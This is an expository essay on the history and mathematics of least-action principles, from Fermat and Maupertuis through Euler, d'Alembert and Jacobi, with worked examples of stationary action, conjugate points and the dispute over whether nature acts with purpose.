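# Non-unique Lagrangians and the dispute over purpose in least-action principles

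## Action, Lagrangians and stationary paths

A least-action principle states a law of motion in terms of whole paths. Under Isaac Newton's laws, the force on a body at each moment fixes its acceleration, and the motion builds up from one moment to the next. A least-action principle instead assigns a single number, the action, to each possible path from start to finish. The body follows the path whose action stays the same, to a first approximation, when the path changes slightly. This path often has the smallest action, but not always.

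The two methods yield the same motions for a very wide range of systems, but they suggest different pictures of what is going on. The French mathematician Pierre Louis Maupertuis published the first principle of this name in 1744. People have argued since about whether it shows purpose in nature, because a body that obeys it looks as if it is aiming at something. But the same motion can often come from several different actions, and some motions come from no action at all, so it is unclear what the body would be aiming at. There is a similar problem with saying that a neural network in training pursues its loss, the number that the training program computes and lowers step by step.

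### From a path to a number

The configuration of a system is the positions of all its parts. Butterfield explains in *Between Laws and Models* (2004) that a system has a finite number of degrees of freedom when a finite list of ordinary numbers is enough to specify its configuration. For a ball moving straight up and down, the height is enough. A path is the configuration as a function of time, x(t), from a starting time t₁ to a finishing time t₂. Because the timing is part of the path, two cars that cover the same road at different speeds follow different paths.

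A Lagrangian, L, is a function of position, velocity and time. It has some value at each moment along a path, and adding up those values over time gives the action, S:

S = ∫ L(x, v, t) dt, taken from t₁ to t₂, with v = dx/dt.

For everyday bodies under forces such as gravity, the usual Lagrangian is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy. A mass m moving at speed v has kinetic energy ½mv² and, at height x near the ground, potential energy mgx, where g is the acceleration due to gravity.

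Comparing actions only makes sense for paths with the same endpoint conditions, meaning the same positions and times at the start and finish. Between the endpoints, the paths can take any course, including ones no real body would follow.

Richard Feynman heard about this from his high-school teacher, and in *A special lecture* he began with the simplest case, a body with no forces on it. He compared it to a drive to school in a set length of time. The driver can race and then brake, reverse for a while, or keep a steady speed. The average speed is the same each time because the distance and time are fixed, but the average of the squared speed varies. If a mass of 1 kg covers 10 metres in 2 seconds at a steady 5 m/s, its action is 25. If it moves at 2 m/s for the first second and 8 m/s for the next, its action is 34. With no potential energy to subtract, steady motion in a straight line has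 the least action, and Newton's first law requires the same motion.

### A ball thrown straight up

Gravity makes the problem more interesting. Take a ball of mass 1 kg, with g rounded to 10 m/s², that is at height 0 at t = 0 and again at height 0 at t = 2 seconds. Those are the endpoint conditions. Now consider the paths

y = c t(2 − t),

where c is a number that can take any value. Every one of these paths starts and finishes in the right place at the right time. The ball leaves the ground at speed 2c and reaches a height of c metres after one second. Its velocity at time t is 2c(1 − t), so the kinetic energy adds up over the two seconds to (4/3)c², and the potential energy to (40/3)c. The action is the difference, (4/3)(c² − 10c).

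| c | Launch speed (m/s) | Top height (m) | Kinetic part | Potential part | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 21.3 | 53.3 | −32 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 33.3 | 66.7 | −33.3 |
| 6 | 12 | 6 | 48 | 80 | −32 |

With c = 0 the ball stays on the ground. Time spent high up lowers the action, because potential energy is subtracted, but getting high and back within two seconds requires speed, which raises the action. The action is lowest at c = 5, which is the true path. A ball that leaves at 10 m/s and loses 10 m/s every second stops after one second, 5 metres up, and lands one second later.

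The action is lowest at c = 5 and also flat there. With c = 5 + h, the action is (4/3)(h² − 25), which has no term linear in h. Changing c from 5 by 0.1 in either direction therefore raises the action by only about 0.013. At c = 4, by contrast, increasing c by 0.1 lowers the action by 0.25, and decreasing it by 0.1 raises the action by 0.28.

Physicists call the action *stationary* at a path where it is flat in this way. No small change to such a path alters the action to first order, that is, in proportion to the size of the change. Feynman gave a short argument that a minimum must be stationary. If some small deviation changed the action in proportion to the deviation's size, the opposite deviation would change it by the same amount in the other direction, so one of the two would bring the action below its supposed minimum. A stationary action may also be a maximum, or neither a maximum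 nor a minimum. The principle requires only that the action be stationary, but it keeps the traditional name "least action".

### The Euler–Lagrange equations

The curves in the table belong to a single family, but a ball could follow curves of any other shape. The calculus of variations provides a test that covers all of them at once.

Let x(t) be the path under test, and let x(t) + εη(t) be a neighbour. Here η(t) is any smooth function that describes the shape of the deviation, and ε is a small number that sets its size. Both paths must satisfy the same endpoint conditions, so η has to be zero at t₁ and at t₂. The deviation changes the position by εη and the velocity by ε dη/dt, so the first-order change in the action is

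δS = ε ∫ [ (∂L/∂x) η + (∂L/∂v) dη/dt ] dt.

The partial derivative ∂L/∂x is the rate at which L changes with position when velocity and time are held fixed, and ∂L/∂v is the rate at which L changes with velocity when position and time are held fixed.

It is tempting to say that both brackets must vanish separately, but η and its derivative are not independent of each other. Integration by parts, which is the product rule for derivatives run backwards, moves the derivative off η:

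δS = ε [ (∂L/∂v) η ], its value at t₂ minus its value at t₁, + ε ∫ [ ∂L/∂x − d/dt(∂L/∂v) ] η dt.

This is the step that uses the fixed endpoints. Since η is zero at t₁ and at t₂, the first term disappears and only the integral remains. The integral must be zero whatever shape η has. Choose an η that is zero everywhere except for a brief bump around one moment. The integral then comes to the value of the square bracket at that moment multiplied by the area of the bump, so the bracket must be zero there. The bump could sit at any moment, so the bracket is zero all along the path:

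d/dt(∂L/∂v) = ∂L/∂x.

This is the Euler–Lagrange equation for one coordinate. A system with several coordinates has one such equation for each. Conversely, if a path satisfies these equations, δS is zero for every permitted deviation. A path therefore obeys the Euler–Lagrange equations exactly when its action is stationary with its endpoints held fixed.

For the ball, L = ½v² − 10y. Then ∂L/∂v is v, ∂L/∂y is −10, and the equation becomes dv/dt = −10, which is Newton's law for a falling body. The only solution with height 0 at both times is y = 5t(2 − t). In this case the action is least as well as stationary, because a deviation η adds exactly ∫ ½(dη/dt)² dt, which is never negative. A ball that rose to the same 5 metres and came down at the same constant speed throughout would have an action of −25, compared with −33.3 for the solution.

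The ball's true path is stationary only among paths that end at the same place and time. Suppose the ball instead ends slightly above the ground at t = 2. Then η is not zero at t₂, and the boundary term stays. That term equals the ball's momentum at the finish, −10, multiplied by the extra height, so ending one centimetre higher lowers the action by about 0.1.

The Lagrangian is not always kinetic minus potential energy either. For a force-free particle of rest mass m₀ moving at a speed v close to the speed of light c, Feynman gave the Lagrangian −m₀c²√(1 − v²/c²), which is not the particle's kinetic energy. He explained that physicists find such formulas by starting from the equations of motion they already know and adjusting them by trial and error until they take the form of a least-action principle. In practice, then, physicists often fit the Lagrangian to known equations of motion, and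 more than one Lagrangian may fit.

### Three principles that people run together

The oldest of the three is about light. In 1662 Pierre de Fermat showed that the bending of light at a surface follows from the assumption that light takes the path of least time. The travel time is ∫ ds/v, the length of each short stretch of the route divided by the speed of light there, summed over the route. Light moves more slowly in water than in air, so the quickest route from a lamp in the air to a point under water is not straight. Glick, in *The Principle of Least Action and Teleological Explanation in Physics*, borrows Feynman's comparison with a lifeguard, who reaches a drowning swimmer soonest by running further along the beach and swimming less. The least-time assumption leads to Snell's law, which states that the sines of the light's angles in air and water, measured from the perpendicular to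 the surface, are in the same ratio as its speeds there.

Maupertuis also began with light, but the quantity he proposed also applies to bodies with mass. In modern form it is ∫ m v ds, mass times speed times distance, summed along the route. The routes being compared join the same two places and have the same total energy, but their arrival times may differ. The principle gives only the shape of the route, such as the ellipse of a planet's orbit. Conservation of energy then determines when the body reaches each point.

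The ball example used William Rowan Hamilton's principle, from the 1830s, in which the action is the integral of kinetic minus potential energy over time, between fixed places and fixed times. It determines both the shape of the path and when the ball reaches each point. Unlike in Maupertuis's principle, the energy may differ between the compared paths and even vary along a single path. A ball on the c = 4 path would have 32 joules of energy at launch and 40 at the top, which is impossible for a freely moving ball. Maupertuis's principle therefore excludes that path from the comparison, whereas under Hamilton's it is included and fails only because its action is not stationary.

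The word "action" first referred to Maupertuis's integral and was later applied to Hamilton's as well. Feynman noted in *A special lecture* that the most pedantic people call the newer quantity "Hamilton's first principal function", but he preferred the shorter name. Most physicists now do too, and they use "action" without a qualifier to mean Hamilton's integral.

### Ends and causes

The dispute about purpose uses Aristotle's vocabulary. He distinguished four kinds of cause, two of which matter here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Causality*, the efficient cause is where a change comes from, and the final cause is the end for which something happens. When an artisan makes a bronze statue, the efficient cause is the art of bronze-casting that the artisan has mastered. The final cause is the statue itself, since the artisan prepares the model and mould,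 then melts and pours the bronze, in order to produce it.

A teleological explanation (from *telos*, Greek for "end") explains something by an end that it serves. It need not involve anybody's wishes or beliefs. Aristotle held that animals regularly grow sharp teeth at the front and broad ones at the back because such teeth are good for biting and chewing, and he did not suppose that anyone had planned this. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz used the same vocabulary for the refraction of light. René Descartes had derived Snell's law from an analogy with colliding balls. In a 1686 passage that Glick quotes, Leibniz judged this derivation "by way of efficient causes" to be much worse than Fermat's.

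A principle that mentions the end of the path sounds teleological. If light takes the quickest path, Feynman asked, "how does it find out?" On Fermat's account, the direction in which a ray leaves the lamp depends on how fast light travels in water that the ray has not yet reached. Lecture notes from the University of Virginia point out how mysterious this seemed in Newton's day, when the leading view was that light is a stream of particles, which would somehow have to work out the fastest route. Feynman's own answer to whether light checks the nearby paths, quoted in Nautilus, was "yes, it does, in a way", for reasons that came from quantum mechanics. The ball raises the same puzzle. Newton's calculation starts from a launch at 10 m/s and gives a landing at t = 2, while the action calculation starts from that landing and gives the launch speed. Taken as an explanation, the action calculation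 has a later event accounting for an earlier one.

This worry is familiar in biology, where Ernst Mayr listed the standing complaints against teleology in 1988. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) repeats his list. Two of the complaints apply closely to the ball. Teleological explanations seem to use future outcomes to explain present facts, and they attribute a mind to something that has none.

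Aristotle insisted that the last stage of a process is its end, or purpose, only if it is also what is best. The ball's return to the ground comes last, but nobody thinks the ball is better off for it. Maupertuis looked for nature's purpose in the smallness of the action instead.

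## The claim that nature economizes, and how its mathematics undid it

Others before Maupertuis had taken a minimum in nature as a sign of economy. In antiquity, Heron of Alexandria derived the law of reflection by assuming that light takes the shortest path from the lamp to the mirror to the eye. Refraction seemed to contradict this, because a ray that bends at the surface of water takes a longer path than the straight line between its endpoints.

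### Fermat counts time instead of distance

Fermat proposed a solution in *Fermat a de la Chambre*, a letter of August 1657 to Marin Cureau de la Chambre, a royal physician with a new book on light. He argued that if one medium resists light twice as much as another, each metre in the first should count double. A bent route with less of its length in the more resistant medium can then have a smaller total than the straight one.

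In *Fermat a C. de la Chambre*, dated 1 January 1662, Fermat supported this with a numerical example. A lamp is 6 units above a flat surface, and a target is 6 units below it and 16 units to one side. Light takes half a unit of time to travel each unit of length above the surface and a whole unit below it. The straight line is 20 units long, half above the surface and half below, so it takes 5 + 10 = 15 units of time. Moving the crossing point one unit towards the target makes the route slightly longer but reduces the time to about 14.6. The quickest route crosses the surface nearly five units beyond the straight line's crossing point and takes about 13.9. The sines of the two angles there are in the ratio 2 to 1, the same as the two speeds, as Snell's law requires.

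Finding the best point in general took a long calculation, which Fermat put off for years. He blamed his laziness and his fear of ending up with some irregular and fanciful ratio. People had also warned him that experiments agreed with Descartes's law of refraction, which he thought Descartes had never proved. When he did the algebra, it gave exactly Descartes's ratio, even though Fermat had assumed that light passes less easily through dense bodies and Descartes had assumed the opposite. He was so astonished that he repeated the work several times.

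### Clerselier's objection

Fermat wrote that nature takes the quickest route in order to shorten its work and finish sooner, so he treated his principle as more than a calculating device. Claude Clerselier, who defended Descartes's physics after Descartes died, attacked this view. In *Clerselier a Fermat*, a letter of 6 May 1662, he called the principle "moral" and not physical, and denied that it could cause anything. He held that the force in each body and the condition of the bodies around it determine what happens. By "nature" he meant only the established order of the world, which acts without foresight or choice. He argued that making the principle a cause would put knowledge into nature.

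Clerselier then followed a ray from a starting point M to a point N on the surface of the water. From N, light takes the same time to reach all underwater points at the same distance, so saving time does not favor any one of them. To pick out the right one, he argued, the ray would have to remember that it had left M with orders to find the quickest route through the new medium, an idea he called imaginary.

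Another of his objections anticipates the later dispute. The straight line is shorter, but light takes less time along the bent one. If nature always takes the shortest way, he asked, who decides whether it should shorten distance or time? Fermat could answer that minimizing time gives the observed law and minimizing distance does not. That is a good reason for a physicist to choose time, but it doesn't explain why nature would minimize it.

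Clerselier ended by offering to make peace. He agreed that nature always takes the quickest route, in the sense that whatever route it takes is the quickest the causes at work allow. Understood this way, the principle cannot be false, because it does not rule out any route.

### Leibniz gives up the minimum

Two technical problems remained. First, followers of Descartes held that light travels faster in water than in air, and if so, the bent ray does not take the quickest route. *Leibniz on Natural Teleology and the Laws of Optics* (McDonough, 2009) recounts that experiments settled that question in Fermat's favour only in the mid-nineteenth century. Second, light reflected from a concave mirror can take the longest route instead of the shortest.

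Suppose a mirror forms part of a circle with a radius of 5 metres, and a lamp and an eye are on opposite sides of the circle's centre, each 3 metres from it. Light reaches the eye from the point of the mirror midway between them, along a route of about 11.66 metres. A route via a point on the mirror 3 metres to one side would be shorter, at about 11.21 metres. If a flat mirror touches the curved one at the midpoint, light reflects there in the same way, but the route via a point 3 metres to one side is longer, at about 12.81 metres. The same ray is therefore the shortest reflected route for the flat mirror and the longest for the curved one.

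Fermat knew of this objection in 1657. He replied that light striking a curve moves as if it had struck the tangent at that point, because a straight line is simpler. This gives the right answer, but as McDonough notes, the Cartesians could see it only as an ad hoc fix for a defective principle.

Leibniz changed the principle instead, proposing that a ray takes the route that is unique in "ease." He calculated a route's ease by multiplying the length of each part by the resistance of the medium and adding the results. For most routes, another route has the same ease: if one crosses a little too far to the left, the other crosses a little too far to the right. The two crossing points merge at the true one, so the true route has no such counterpart. In modern terms, the ease is stationary there, whether it is a minimum, as for the flat mirror, or a maximum, as for the curved one. Because Leibniz's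 formula uses resistance instead of speed, he could also avoid the dispute over the speed of light.

Leibniz thought that optics had room for both kinds of explanation. He tried to improve both Descartes's derivation, which used efficient causes, and Fermat's, which used final causes. According to McDonough, he valued final causes for their use in making discoveries, and he was sure that Snell had first found the law of refraction by reasoning like Fermat's. But Leibniz's version of the principle allows a maximum as well as a minimum, so it gives up the idea of thrift that had made Fermat's attractive.

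### Maupertuis gives nature a budget

Maupertuis wanted to restore the claim that nature economizes, but he accepted Newton's view that particles of light move faster in denser media. *Mathematizing Metaphysics* (Veldman 2023) describes Maupertuis's 1744 paper as an attempt to reconcile this view with the idea that nature acts by the simplest means. If light speeds up in water, Fermat was wrong that it minimizes time. Maupertuis also saw no reason for nature to save time rather than distance, so he expected both to count. He multiplied speed by distance, and later by mass as well.

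The two formulas lead to the same law of refraction from opposite assumptions about where light travels faster. Least time puts the sines of the angles in the same ratio as the speeds. Maupertuis multiplied each distance by the speed instead of dividing by it, which inverts the ratio of speeds. For light passing from air into water, the measured ratio of the sines is about 4/3, so light is about a third faster in air on Fermat's principle and about a third faster in water on Maupertuis's. The angles alone could not show which quantity nature economizes, if either.

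Maupertuis called action "the true expense of Nature" and described it as a fund that nature saves up. In 1746 he extended the principle to every change in nature. Gondran and Gondran (2012), in *The Principle of Least Action as interpreted by Nature*, quote his remark that the principle was "so worthy of the supreme Being". He took its simplicity and reach as evidence of God's design.

Leonhard Euler had used an equivalent principle in 1744, probably before Maupertuis and without knowing of his work. He wrote down the action integral for a particle under various forces and stated that it is a minimum. Euler hoped that somebody would derive this from nature's purposes, by an inquiry into "the innermost laws of Nature and final causes", but he did not claim to have done so himself. He always gave Maupertuis the credit and spent several years defending him.

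What Maupertuis and Euler defended went further than Leibniz's principle. It named one quantity and had nature spend as little of it as possible. Veldman draws from Maupertuis's remarks three conditions that such a view has to meet:

- **Budget:** action is a kind of resource that nature can spend or save.
- **Minimization:** natural processes keep the action as small as possible.
- **Universality:** the principle covers all physical processes.

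All three ideas sound harmless in words, and nothing in general philosophy seems to rule out nature having a limited quantity of something and using it sparingly. The trouble began when Maupertuis and Euler had to express these ideas in mathematics.

### Action as money

Maupertuis justified his formula by the intuition that nature should expend more to move a heavier body, or to move a body faster or farther. Mass times speed times distance grows in all three cases, but so does mass times speed squared times distance, and so do countless other formulas. Jean le Rond d'Alembert, an editor of the French *Encyclopédie*, made a similar complaint in his 1754 article on cosmology. He wrote that people can combine space and time in as many ways as they like and call any of the results action, without making the underlying idea clearer.

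The comparison with money also requires a meaningful zero and sign, because spending nothing differs from spending ten coins, and paying differs from being paid. Veldman points out that action has neither. Euler observed in a paper of 1753 that its sign and scale do not matter, and that it contains an additive constant. Suppose we add 100 to every action in the earlier table for the thrown ball. The true path still has the lowest value, although no value is now negative. If we then reverse all the signs, the true path has the highest value. The ball moves the same way each time, so we can't tell from its motion whether it has spent much, little or nothing.

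There was a further embarrassment in the algebra. The distance that a body covers in a short time dt is ds = v dt, so

∫ m v ds = ∫ m v² dt.

For example, a mass of 2 kg that moves 6 metres at 3 m/s takes 2 seconds. Mass times speed times distance is 2 × 3 × 6 = 36, and mass times speed squared times time is 2 × 9 × 2 = 36. The quantity mv² was Leibniz's *vis viva*, or "living force", which is twice what physicists now call kinetic energy. Leibniz held that nature conserves it. In 1756 the mathematician Patrick d'Arcy asked which of the two expressions measures what nature really uses up, and whether nature minimizes its action or conserves it.

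Strictly speaking, there is no contradiction here. A body's *vis viva* can stay constant while its total over the journey is as small as possible, just as a taxi that charges a fixed rate per minute costs least on the quickest trip. But the constancy did weaken the idea that nature economizes. If *vis viva* never runs down, it is hard to see what nature has used up by the end of the journey, or why it should use less.

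### Cases where the action is greatest

Most accounts of the dispute concentrate on the condition that the action be a minimum. Maupertuis did not simply confuse a stationary quantity with a smallest one, since the "law of rest" he published in 1740 for bodies in balance allowed a certain quantity to be either a minimum or a maximum. He gave that law no purpose. He first argued from nature's thrift in 1744, when he inferred from it that the action must be least. Veldman concludes that he chose the minimum because his metaphysics required it.

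Euler called the quantity in the law of rest the "effort", which corresponds to potential energy in modern physics. In 1753 he described a balanced system in which the effort is at a maximum. A rigid bar turns about its midpoint and carries a weight at one end. The other end presses against a frictionless wall in a position that keeps the weighted end up. The balance is unstable. Apart from the lack of friction, the case is physically realistic, so Euler could not dismiss it as a mathematical curiosity.

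A defender could make the weaker claim that nature only tends towards a minimum. After a slight push, the bar leaves its position and never returns, whereas a weight hanging below its support swings back, so nature's preference may show in what lasts. Veldman takes this defence seriously, but it means that nature has ends it sometimes fails to reach.

It also does not answer the objection from the concave mirror, which d'Alembert and d'Arcy now raised again. The action can be a maximum there because of a property of the ellipse. Every point on an ellipse has the same total distance from two fixed points inside it, its foci. Suppose an ellipse has the lamp and the eye as its foci and passes through the point where the light reflects. A route through any point inside the ellipse is then shorter, and a route through any point outside it is longer. A flat mirror that touches the ellipse lies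 outside it everywhere else, so the neighbouring routes are longer. A mirror that curves more sharply than the ellipse lies inside it, so the neighbouring routes are shorter. Because the light moves at the same speed throughout, the longest of these routes also has the greatest action. Unlike the bar, the ray does not leave this route when slightly disturbed. Neither Maupertuis nor Euler seems to have answered the objection directly.

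### Light, collisions and rest

The third condition, universality, mattered most to both men because it was supposed to set the principle above its rivals. Maupertuis criticized the conservation of *vis viva* as true only for certain bodies. He meant his own principle to apply to everything, and in his 1746 memoir he set out to derive from it the laws of collision, the lever and light.

The formula Maupertuis had used for light did not work for levers or collisions. A balanced lever does not move, so it has no path to compare with others, and the action is zero whatever the arrangement. Colliding bodies do have paths, but the problem is to find their speeds afterwards. Maupertuis therefore wrote a new statement of the principle for each kind of problem.

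For two lumps of clay that collide and stick together, his rule is to choose the final speed that minimizes the sum of each lump's mass times the square of its change in speed. If a 1 kg lump moving at 6 m/s hits a 2 kg lump at rest, a final speed of 2 m/s gives a total of 1 × 4² + 2 × 2² = 24, while 1 and 3 m/s both give 27. The rule correctly gives 2 m/s, but it compares final speeds instead of paths, and it minimizes a different quantity from the one for light.

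For bodies at rest, Maupertuis imagined a tiny movement away from balance and required its action to be least. Applied to a lever, this rule gives the pivot position at which two weights balance. But as Veldman notes, the experimenter decides where to put the pivot. If the weights balance, it is hardly because nature chose to save anything.

So Maupertuis had three related principles, and D'Alembert complained that the modifications were more or less arbitrary. He also objected that when perfectly hard bodies collide, their speed changes instantly, so the action of the change is zero and there is nothing to minimize.

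### Euler's attempted proof

By this time the dispute had become a public scandal. In 1751 the mathematician Samuel König published an attack calling the principle false and accusing Maupertuis of plagiarism. The definition of action did come from Leibniz, but the claim that nature minimizes it was Maupertuis's. Voltaire mocked Maupertuis in print, and clergymen objected to his replacing their arguments from design with his own. Euler sided with Maupertuis and complained that König claimed to have overthrown the principle by demonstrations "not Metaphysical, but Geometrical".

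In 1753 Euler tried to repair the weakest point in Maupertuis's argument by proving that the law of rest and the principle for moving bodies are equivalent. This would unite at least two of Maupertuis's three rules. Euler worked out in detail only how the principle for moving bodies follows from the law of rest.

Euler had to assume the conservation of *vis viva*, which already limited the result to systems that obey it. He also had to get from single moments to whole paths, because the law of rest concerns the effort in one arrangement of the bodies, while the principle for motion concerns a total over time. He did this by appealing to purpose. If nature intends to use as little effort as possible in bodies at rest, he reasoned, it must also intend to use as little as possible in moving bodies, summed over all the moments of the motion.

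Veldman observes that no theorem supports this step. One is needed because finding what is least at each moment separately need not tell us which path a moving body takes. The thrown ball would have the least potential energy at every moment if it stayed on the ground, yet it rises 5 metres and comes back.

Even with this assumption, Euler's argument implies that nature makes the action as large as possible, the reverse of what he had set out to prove. When energy is conserved, a body moves slowly where the effort is large and quickly where it is small. The total effort over the path is therefore a constant minus a multiple of the action, so minimizing the effort maximizes the action.

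Euler replied that the difference between a maximum and a minimum, though it may seem large, is "of no consequence in Nature itself". This is fair mathematically, since the equations of motion come out the same, but it is disastrous as a defence of Maupertuis. Euler had used nature's intention to save effort as a step in the proof, and he now had to deny that minimizing effort differs from maximizing it. In Veldman's account, Euler gave up minimization to achieve universality, even though his argument for universality relied on it.

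### Why the idea lost its supporters

Historians disagree about how much these difficulties mattered. On an old account, Francis Bacon, Descartes and Spinoza had already removed purpose from physics in the seventeenth century. In a later chapter that Veldman discusses, McDonough argued instead that purpose kept a significant place in Enlightenment physics. Euler is strong evidence for McDonough's view, because he was the leading mathematician of the age and endorsed the idea that nature economizes in several works between 1744 and 1753. Veldman accepts that the idea played a part in the principle's early development, and asks why it disappeared so soon afterwards.

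Helmut Pulte, in a German study of 1989, gives more weight to philosophical trends and general arguments against final causes. Such arguments were common, and Clerselier's letter shows how early people applied them to this kind of principle. But d'Alembert is hard to explain this way. He distrusted final causes and could have dismissed Maupertuis on that ground alone. Instead he praised him for making a vague idea precise, then examined its formal problems at length. His distrust of final causes may still have made him quicker to find those problems.

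Matthias Schramm held in 2005 that the concave mirror was enough by itself to refute the claim that nature economizes. Neither Maupertuis nor Euler replied to the objection directly, which supports his view. Against it, the objection was already circulating in 1657, when Fermat answered it, and Euler still supported Maupertuis's principle nearly a century later. D'Alembert also mentioned the mirror only briefly. Veldman sketches a possible reply, that nature chooses the least action wherever a minimum exists and some mirrors don't provide one. This would make the principle less than universal, so the reply works only for someone willing to give up the third condition.

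Veldman argues that the three conditions failed together, and that scientists rejected the idea because nobody could give it a consistent mathematical form. The criticisms by d'Alembert and d'Arcy fit this well. D'Arcy also raised another formal problem, that the principle does not always single out one path. The evidence about Euler is weaker. He never withdrew his support in print, but after 1753 he stopped discussing purpose in connection with action, and in a popular letter of November 1760 he treated the principle as just a consequence of bodies being unable to pass through each other. Veldman takes his silence as a change of mind. That may be right, but the quarrel with König had also given Euler good reason to avoid the subject. Maupertuis never changed his view.

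### Lagrange and Jacobi

The mathematicians who developed the principle further saw little value in the idea that nature economizes. As a young man, Joseph-Louis Lagrange wrote to Euler about "least action", but he dropped the phrase from his memoir of 1760. In his *Méchanique analitique* of 1788, he dismissed the argument over whether nature minimizes action or conserves it, because he thought both sides had treated vague and arbitrary names as the essence of the laws of nature. He found Maupertuis's applications too particular to establish a general principle, and he made clear that the true principle allows a maximum as well as a minimum. He kept the name "least action" for what he called "a simple result of the laws of Mechanics", though he admitted that the name was improper.

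Carl Gustav Jacobi went further in his lectures of 1842–43, by removing time from the formula. A body with fixed total energy E has a definite speed at each place, which depends on the potential energy V there. For a single body, mv equals √(2m(E − V)), so Maupertuis's action becomes

∫ √(2m(E − V)) ds.

The formula now contains the length of the route, with each short stretch weighted by the square root of an energy difference, and no longer includes speed or time. Maupertuis had justified his formula on the grounds that it takes more to move a body faster and farther, but nobody has a similar intuition about the square root. Jacobi insisted that this was the principle's true form, and told his students that when it is written this way, "it is hard to find a metaphysical cause for the principle of least action".

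## When the action is least and when it is only stationary

In 1837, Jacobi worked out how to tell whether a stationary action is also a minimum. Maupertuis's critics had relied on particular cases, such as the concave mirror and Euler's balanced bar, but Jacobi's method applies to any motion with a known action. For ordinary mechanical systems, the action is a minimum on every short stretch of a true path, but often not on a long one, and it is never a maximum.

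### The second variation

A small deviation εη from a true path leaves the action unchanged to first order, so whether the path is a minimum depends on the next term, which is proportional to ε². Mathematicians call this term the second variation. For a body of mass m with potential energy V(x), it is

δ²S = ½ε² ∫ [ m (dη/dt)² − V″ η² ] dt,

where V″ is the second derivative of the potential energy with respect to position, taken along the true path. The first part comes from kinetic energy and is never negative. The second part lowers the action wherever V″ is positive, which means wherever a graph of the potential energy curves upwards like a bowl.

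If the total is positive for every permitted η, the path has less action than all its close neighbours. If it is positive for some η and negative for others, the path is a saddle point of the action, like a mountain pass, which is the lowest point on the ridge and the highest point on the road across it.

The thrown ball's potential energy is proportional to its height, so V″ is zero and the action is a minimum however long the flight lasts. Gray and Taylor show in *When action is not least* (2007) that the same holds for a body moving straight up or down far above the Earth, where gravity weakens with height and V″ is negative. But they note that such cases are few compared with those in which V″ is positive somewhere.

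### A weight on a spring

The simplest of these is the harmonic oscillator, such as a weight on a spring, with potential energy ½mω²x². Here ω is the frequency in radians per second, so half a swing takes a time π/ω. Consider a motion that lasts from t = 0 to t = T, and add the disturbance ε sin(nπt/T), where n is a whole number. The disturbance is zero at both ends and has n half-waves in between. Its second variation is

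δ²S = ¼ε²mT [ (nπ/T)² − ω² ].

There are no higher-order terms for this potential energy, so the formula gives the whole change in action, even for a large disturbance. The table shows the change for a 1 kg weight that completes half a swing in one second, with a disturbance of 1 metre.

| Duration T (s) | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +3.7 | +18.5 | +43.2 |
| 1 | 0 | +7.4 | +19.7 |
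| 1.5 | −2.1 | +2.9 | +11.1 |
| 2.5 | −5.2 | −2.2 | +2.7 |

Every permitted disturbance is a sum of these waves, and it changes the action by the sum of their separate changes. Over half a second, each wave raises the action, so any disturbance does too, and the true path is a minimum. Over exactly one second, the single half-wave leaves the action unchanged. Over 1.5 seconds, the half-wave lowers the action while the faster waves still raise it, so the true path is a saddle point.

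The same figures apply to a weight that hangs at rest, whose action is zero. Over 1.5 seconds, a path that goes 1 metre out and back along a single half-wave has an action of −2.1. If it goes 2 metres out, the action is −8.2, and going further lowers it without limit. The weight therefore stays at rest even though there is no least action for nature to choose.

This also undermines the fallback position that nature tends towards a minimum and misses it only in unstable arrangements like Euler's bar. The lecture notes *stationary action* use the oscillator to refute a modern version of this idea, that stability must make the action a minimum. A marble at rest at the bottom of a bowl is stable, but the action of its path stops being a minimum after the time half an oscillation would take. A marble balanced on top of a dome, where V″ is negative, has the least action for as long as it stays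 there, although the slightest push would send it off.

### Why the action is never greatest

The action of a true path is never a maximum, so Lagrange was also mistaken when he corrected Maupertuis by allowing a maximum as well as a minimum. Jacobi argued that adding tiny, very rapid wiggles to the middle of any true path greatly increases the kinetic energy but barely changes the potential energy, so the action goes up. In the oscillator formula, (nπ/T)² exceeds ω² once n is large enough, whatever T is. Gray and Taylor easily found about two dozen textbooks that wrongly allow a maximum, and admit that they had made the same error.

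Maupertuis's own action, the integral of mass times speed over distance, can't be a maximum either. Edward Routh argued that the body could go back over part of its route and then forward again. Its energy fixes its speed at each place, so the extra distance can only add to the total. Similarly, the actual ray at a concave mirror is the longest only among routes made of two straight pieces, and a zigzag would be longer. D'Alembert's objection still holds, because the ray's route is not the shortest.

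### Where neighbouring paths meet again

Jacobi's test can be stated geometrically, without the second variation. On a globe, the shortest route from the North Pole to any other place runs along a meridian. All the meridians meet again at the South Pole, about 20,000 km away. A traveller who continues along the same meridian for another 1,000 km has gone 21,000 km, but could have reached the same place in 19,000 km by going down the other side of the globe. Gray and Taylor imagine a rubber band stretched over a slippery sphere along the longer route. The band springs back if someone tugs it slightly in one place, but if someone pulls the whole band to one side, it slides around to the shorter route.

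The South Pole is the *conjugate point* of the North Pole, which Gray and Taylor call its kinetic focus. In mechanics, we can find a conjugate point by launching two identical bodies from the same place at the same moment with slightly different velocities. The conjugate point is the place and time at which they first meet again, in the limit as the difference in velocity shrinks to zero. A path that ends before its conjugate point has the least action among its neighbours, and one that continues past it is a saddle point of the action.

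Suppose a true path runs from P through its conjugate point Q to a later point R. A neighbouring true path also leads from P to Q, with practically the same action. A body could follow this neighbour to Q and then the original path to R, with practically the same total action. But this combined path has a corner at Q, where the velocity changes suddenly, and cutting the corner lowers the action. So a path close to the original has less action than the original.

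Balls thrown upwards at slightly different speeds keep drawing apart, so they have no conjugate point. A weight launched from the middle of its swing at speed v₀ has position (v₀/ω) sin ωt, which is zero at t = π/ω for every v₀. All such weights therefore meet after half a period, which is when the table shows that the action stops being a minimum.

For most oscillators the conjugate point comes earlier or later than half a swing. Gray and Taylor consider a star that moves back and forth through the plane of a galaxy, which pulls it inwards with a constant force on either side. Our ball would move the same way if it could fall through the ground and gravity then pulled it upwards. Launched at 10 m/s, it would return to ground level after 2 seconds, which is half a swing, but its action would remain a minimum for 2.67 seconds, a third longer. When the potential energy rises as the fourth power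 of distance, the action remains a minimum for only about 65 per cent of half a swing.

### Planets and high throws

Planetary orbits have conjugate points as well. Suppose several satellites leave one point at the same speed in different directions within one plane. Their elliptical orbits have different shapes but the same period, so they all return to the starting point together. Gray and Taylor conclude that, among paths in that plane, Hamilton's action is least for any part of an orbit shorter than one full revolution.

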